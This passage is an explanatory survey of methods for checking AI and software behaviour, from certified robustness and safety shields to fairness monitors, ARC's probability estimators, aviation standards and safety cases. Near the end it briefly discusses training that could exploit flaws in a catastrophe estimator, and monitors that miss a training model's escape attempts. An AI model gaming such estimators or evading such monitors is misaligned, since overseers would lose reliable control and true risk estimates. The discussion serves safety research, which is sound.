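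The certificate applies only to the vote, so the original network may still change its answer when an attribute changes slightly. It also does not guarantee that the decision was right. Adding votes extends the radius only a little, from 3.8σ when all of 100,000 copies agree to about 4.3σ when all of a million do. More noise also extends the radius but makes the network less accurate.

Cohen and his co-authors tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With σ at 0.25, the vote labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% of images were both correctly labelled and certified to a radius of 0.5. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and about 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the certified share from 49% to 71% by using a second network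 to remove the noise from each copy before a large classifier labelled it. Branch and bound cannot certify nearly as large a share of images on networks of this size.

A radius of 0.5 is small for an image, though. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet photograph, each number can change by about a third of one brightness level.

### Guards around an unproved component

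A shield is a small program that checks each action a learned system proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute a shield from a specification and a model of the environment.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot moves a whole number of squares at each step, can change that number by at most one between steps, and must never hit the closed door ahead. The shield allows a speed of u only if the door is at least u(u + 1)/2 squares away. If the door is five squares away, the robot may choose speed 2, which needs three squares, but not speed 3, which needs six. After any permitted move, slowing down by one is also permitted, so the robot always has a safe choice and can stop in time. This is a loop invariant, and it holds however badly the learned part performs.

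When no formula is available, a program can find the safe situations by elimination. It removes every situation that is already a crash, then removes those in which every action might lead to a removed situation, and repeats the second step until there are none left to remove. The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead to a removed situation.

Developers can test the learned part for usefulness, while the proof covers only the shield. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the surroundings, including its assumption that the brakes work. The property being proved must also be one that the robot can control. No shield can stop a person from walking into a stationary robot, so the specification would have to forbid the robot from moving into people.

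A shield could also have limited the vancomycin network's doses. The network's verifiers proved that the concentration c plus k times the dose never exceeds a safe limit. One line of code that caps the dose at (limit − c)/k would ensure the same bound for any network, including one too large to verify. Any errors in the drug model would also affect the cap, and the cap wouldn't make the doses effective.

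Fairness is harder to enforce this way because approval rates depend on many decisions. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that monitor a stream of decisions and overturn some, so that the system meets a chosen fairness measure at the lowest expected cost. One of the paper's four algorithms guarantees this at the end of a fixed number of decisions, and the other three do so at regular intervals.

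Suppose the bank wants the approval rates of two groups to be within ten percentage points of each other after 100 decisions. The shield needs to track only the number of approvals and refusals in each group, which makes about 4.6 million possible combinations. A program can work backwards from the last decision to calculate, for every combination, whether to accept or overturn the next decision. Estimates of who will apply and what each reversal costs affect the total cost of the reversals, but not whether the final rates comply.

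Such a guarantee can tightly constrain decisions when one group is small. If only one of the hundred applicants belongs to group B, that group's approval rate is either 0 or 100%, so group A's rate must also be near 0 or 100%. The shield may also overturn a decision solely because of the applicant's group, which violates the swap property.

A monitor only measures a system's behaviour, so people must decide how to respond. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) built monitors that update an estimate of a system's bias after every decision, with a proved margin of error that shrinks as decisions accumulate. In their experiments, which included a simulated bank, each update took less than a millisecond. The proof assumes that the system's behaviour follows fixed, though unknown, probabilities. If the bank retrains its software, older decisions are no longer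 evidence about the new version.

Somebody also has to choose what a monitor measures. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS's false-positive rates differed by race, and the developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that the same score implied the same risk in each group. AVOIR, a monitoring tool, confirmed both claims. Vadlamani and colleagues want monitoring to continue as long as a system is in use, but acknowledge that true outcomes may arrive late or never.

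### Questioning a program after an accident

An investigator can ask exact questions about one incident even when nobody can write a specification that covers every input. The tool soid is designed for such questions, and Judson and colleagues used it to tell a careful self-driving car from a reckless one and from one designed to crash. The investigator first chooses which values in the log may vary. The tool then runs the program with symbols in place of those values and records the conditions under which the program takes each path through its code. A solver searches those paths for a case in which the car waits, if the question is whether it might have waited, or for a case in which it doesn't move, if the question is whether it would always have moved.

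The tool leaves out the case that really happened, so an answer can't rest on that case alone. A person chooses the questions, often based on earlier answers. The times below are for the three versions of the car.

| Question | Paths through the code | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car do? | 1 | about 4 |
| What if the other car had signalled differently? | 3 | about 8 |
| The same, with a third car nearby | 3 | 16 to 17 |
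| The same as the second question, with the other car anywhere in a range of positions | 19 | 138 to 280 |

For each kind of question, searching for one example took about as long as checking a claim about every case. Claims about every case are usually harder to verify, but here the log had already fixed most of the inputs.

In another test, a program calculated a patient's body mass index to judge health risk. It expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. This made the index about 700 times too small, so the program classed a patient of about 250 pounds as low risk. The investigator asked whether any weight would have produced a high-risk result, and the tool found one in four seconds. That weight would presumably have been absurd enough to expose the mistake. Judson and colleagues point out that examining the decision rule alone would miss this bug, because the rule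 was correct.

The method needs no model of traffic because it determines only what the car would have decided. For the same reason, it can't show whether a different decision would have prevented the crash. A manufacturer with software like Volkswagen's could defeat the method by handing over a false log or a different program. The method also assumes that the program makes no random choices, and it doesn't yet handle deep neural networks.

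### Testing complaints

An investigator needs an incident to start from, but one person who was refused a loan can't tell whether other people had the same experience. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting individual complaints about a system and testing, as they arrive, whether any group makes a disproportionate number of them.

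Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants but files 20% of complaints. Its share of complaints is then β = 2 times its share of applicants. The group may complain more readily, so the investigator assumes that its number of complaints per actual harm is at most b times the average. The group's rate of harm is then at least β/b times the average. If b is 1.25, members of this group suffer harm at least 1.6 times as often as the average applicant.

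If an ordinary 5% test is repeated after every complaint, it will eventually raise a false alarm. One of Dai and colleagues' solutions works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary £1 is bet on the next complaint coming from that group, and the winnings are carried forward to later bets. The odds would be fair if the group's share of complaints were exactly β times its share of applicants. If its true share of complaints is no higher than that, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. With 29 groups, the threshold is raised to 29 times £20, or £580, to keep the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

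If β is 2 and the group makes up 10% of applicants, staking the maximum allowed multiplies the money by 1.8 after each complaint from the group and by 0.8 after each complaint from anyone else. If half of the complaints come from the group, the money grows by about 20% per complaint and reaches £580 after about 35 complaints.

To try this out, Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm across 29 age and sex groups. Their tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the type of test and on β. These alarms would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021.

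This is quick, but the tests relied on somebody knowing to look for myocarditis, which doctors had learned from individual cases. The 34-report result also came from a version that limits false alarms only approximately. The betting version needed 61 to 80 reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports at random, it found a harmed group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of 100 trials.

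The theorem limits false alarms about who complains and, with the assumption about b, about who suffers harm. It does not guarantee that the test will detect a group that underreports harm. If a group suffers twice the average harm but reports it at half the average rate, its share of complaints looks normal. Patients whom the health-care program passed over would probably have filed no reports.

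### Arguments that stay open to revision

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe something they can't prove. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If the primality of two numbers that differ by two were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. Known connections between the two numbers change the estimate by about 30%, and no proof rules out a larger correction.

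In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal system. Their "heuristic estimator" would always give a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a proof. The estimator would treat quantities as unrelated until someone supplied an argument that they are connected, and would then revise its guess.

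The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. One number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as accepting valid proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect valid arguments to make an estimate worse sometimes. Someone who chose which arguments to submit could perhaps exploit that.

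The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such estimates to find out how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is then one in 10^18. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 tests, or 32,000 years at a million tests a second, but measuring the conditions separately takes only about 3 million tests. The estimate is reliable only if there is good reason to believe the conditions are independent. If they in fact always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

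ARC calls a method "mechanistic" if it works from the structure of the network and not from a sample. Suppose a network takes a 100-bit input and returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling suggests that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default guess of 0 would count only those hundred inputs, out of 2^100, as returning 1 until it was given an argument that covered the rest. Dijkstra took much the same view of black-box tests.

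ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. It hopes such methods will do much better on trained networks, because training gives these networks structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success so far, a method that estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any input. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The crudest version tracks little more than averages. Finer versions also track how the units vary together and how far their values depart from a bell curve.

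On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event in question became rarer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the advantage also grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers smooth polynomial units, while the experiments used ReLUs.

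These networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were random noise. A trained network contains many connections between its units that the method might miss, and a bank could hardly use a bell curve to describe its future applicants. Earlier work at ARC studied small trained language models, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, reports that methods with access to the weights beat plain sampling there too.

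Comparisons with sampling need care when events are rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that someone who always guesses zero will have a tiny squared error without learning anything. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, that error is 10^−18. A useful method's error must be small relative to the probability itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Such training would also reward the model for any flaw that made the estimate too low, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even while training effectively searches for its mistakes.

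### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also start from an explanation of how a network works, but require a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower limits on how often the transformers were right.

A network that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works, for example that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 separately trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits on its accuracy.

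The main obstacle was that small errors accumulate. A trained network never matches its explanation exactly, and a proof must allow for the worst case, in which all the differences push the same way. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but a proof based only on their sizes must allow for 100. A heuristic estimator would give a more realistic but uncertain figure, based on the presumption that the errors mostly cancel.

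Ordinary testing takes much less computation than either to estimate an average such as accuracy. The 18,400 random tests that were enough to estimate an approval rate to within one percentage point would also be enough to estimate accuracy that closely, for a network of any size. Compact proofs are therefore not yet a practical alternative to sampling.

### How aviation divides the work

Civil aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace every requirement through to code and tests. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some of the testing with formal proof, provided they justify that the proof method is sound and state every assumption it relies on.

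Under the supplement, a proof can replace tests that check code against its requirements. Those tests could also reveal unintended code, because code that no test reached might be code that nobody had asked for. Engineers who replace the tests must therefore show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They must still run tests on the actual computer, since a proof about the program doesn't show how it behaves on that hardware. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced tests of small program units with proofs.

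Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft is recorded as having crashed because certified software failed, but this depends on what counts as a failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, so an attempt to prove that it met them would have succeeded.

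These standards depend on engineers being able to trace code to requirements, which they can't do for the weights of a neural network. EUROCAE, a European standards body, therefore set up a working group with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on certifying learned components. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and check the trained network in them. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for rules based on this approach.

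In 2023, EASA also worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace to try formal methods on a real candidate, a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. A verifier can check that small sensor errors barely change the estimate and that signs of greater wear never increase it. Tests on real parts are still needed to check whether the estimate is accurate.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. These runs produce the most capable models.

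A safety case can combine every kind of evidence discussed here. For example, to support the claim that a model in training can't attack outside computers, a proof might show that the isolation software blocks all traffic, an inspection might show that engineers installed it correctly, and red-teaming might show how often a monitor misses an attempt to escape. The inspection matters as much as the proof. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had internet access because two organisations misunderstood each other, which no proof about the software would have revealed. If the safety case needs three claims and each has at most a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%.

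A bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. An official review three years later found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's proposal would face the same risk if developers wrote and approved their own cases.

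A model changes throughout a training run, so red-team results from one week may not apply the next. The developer would have to repeat the tests and decide in advance which results would stop the run. A proof about the isolation software doesn't depend on the model, so it would remain valid as long as nobody changed the software or the machines it runs on.
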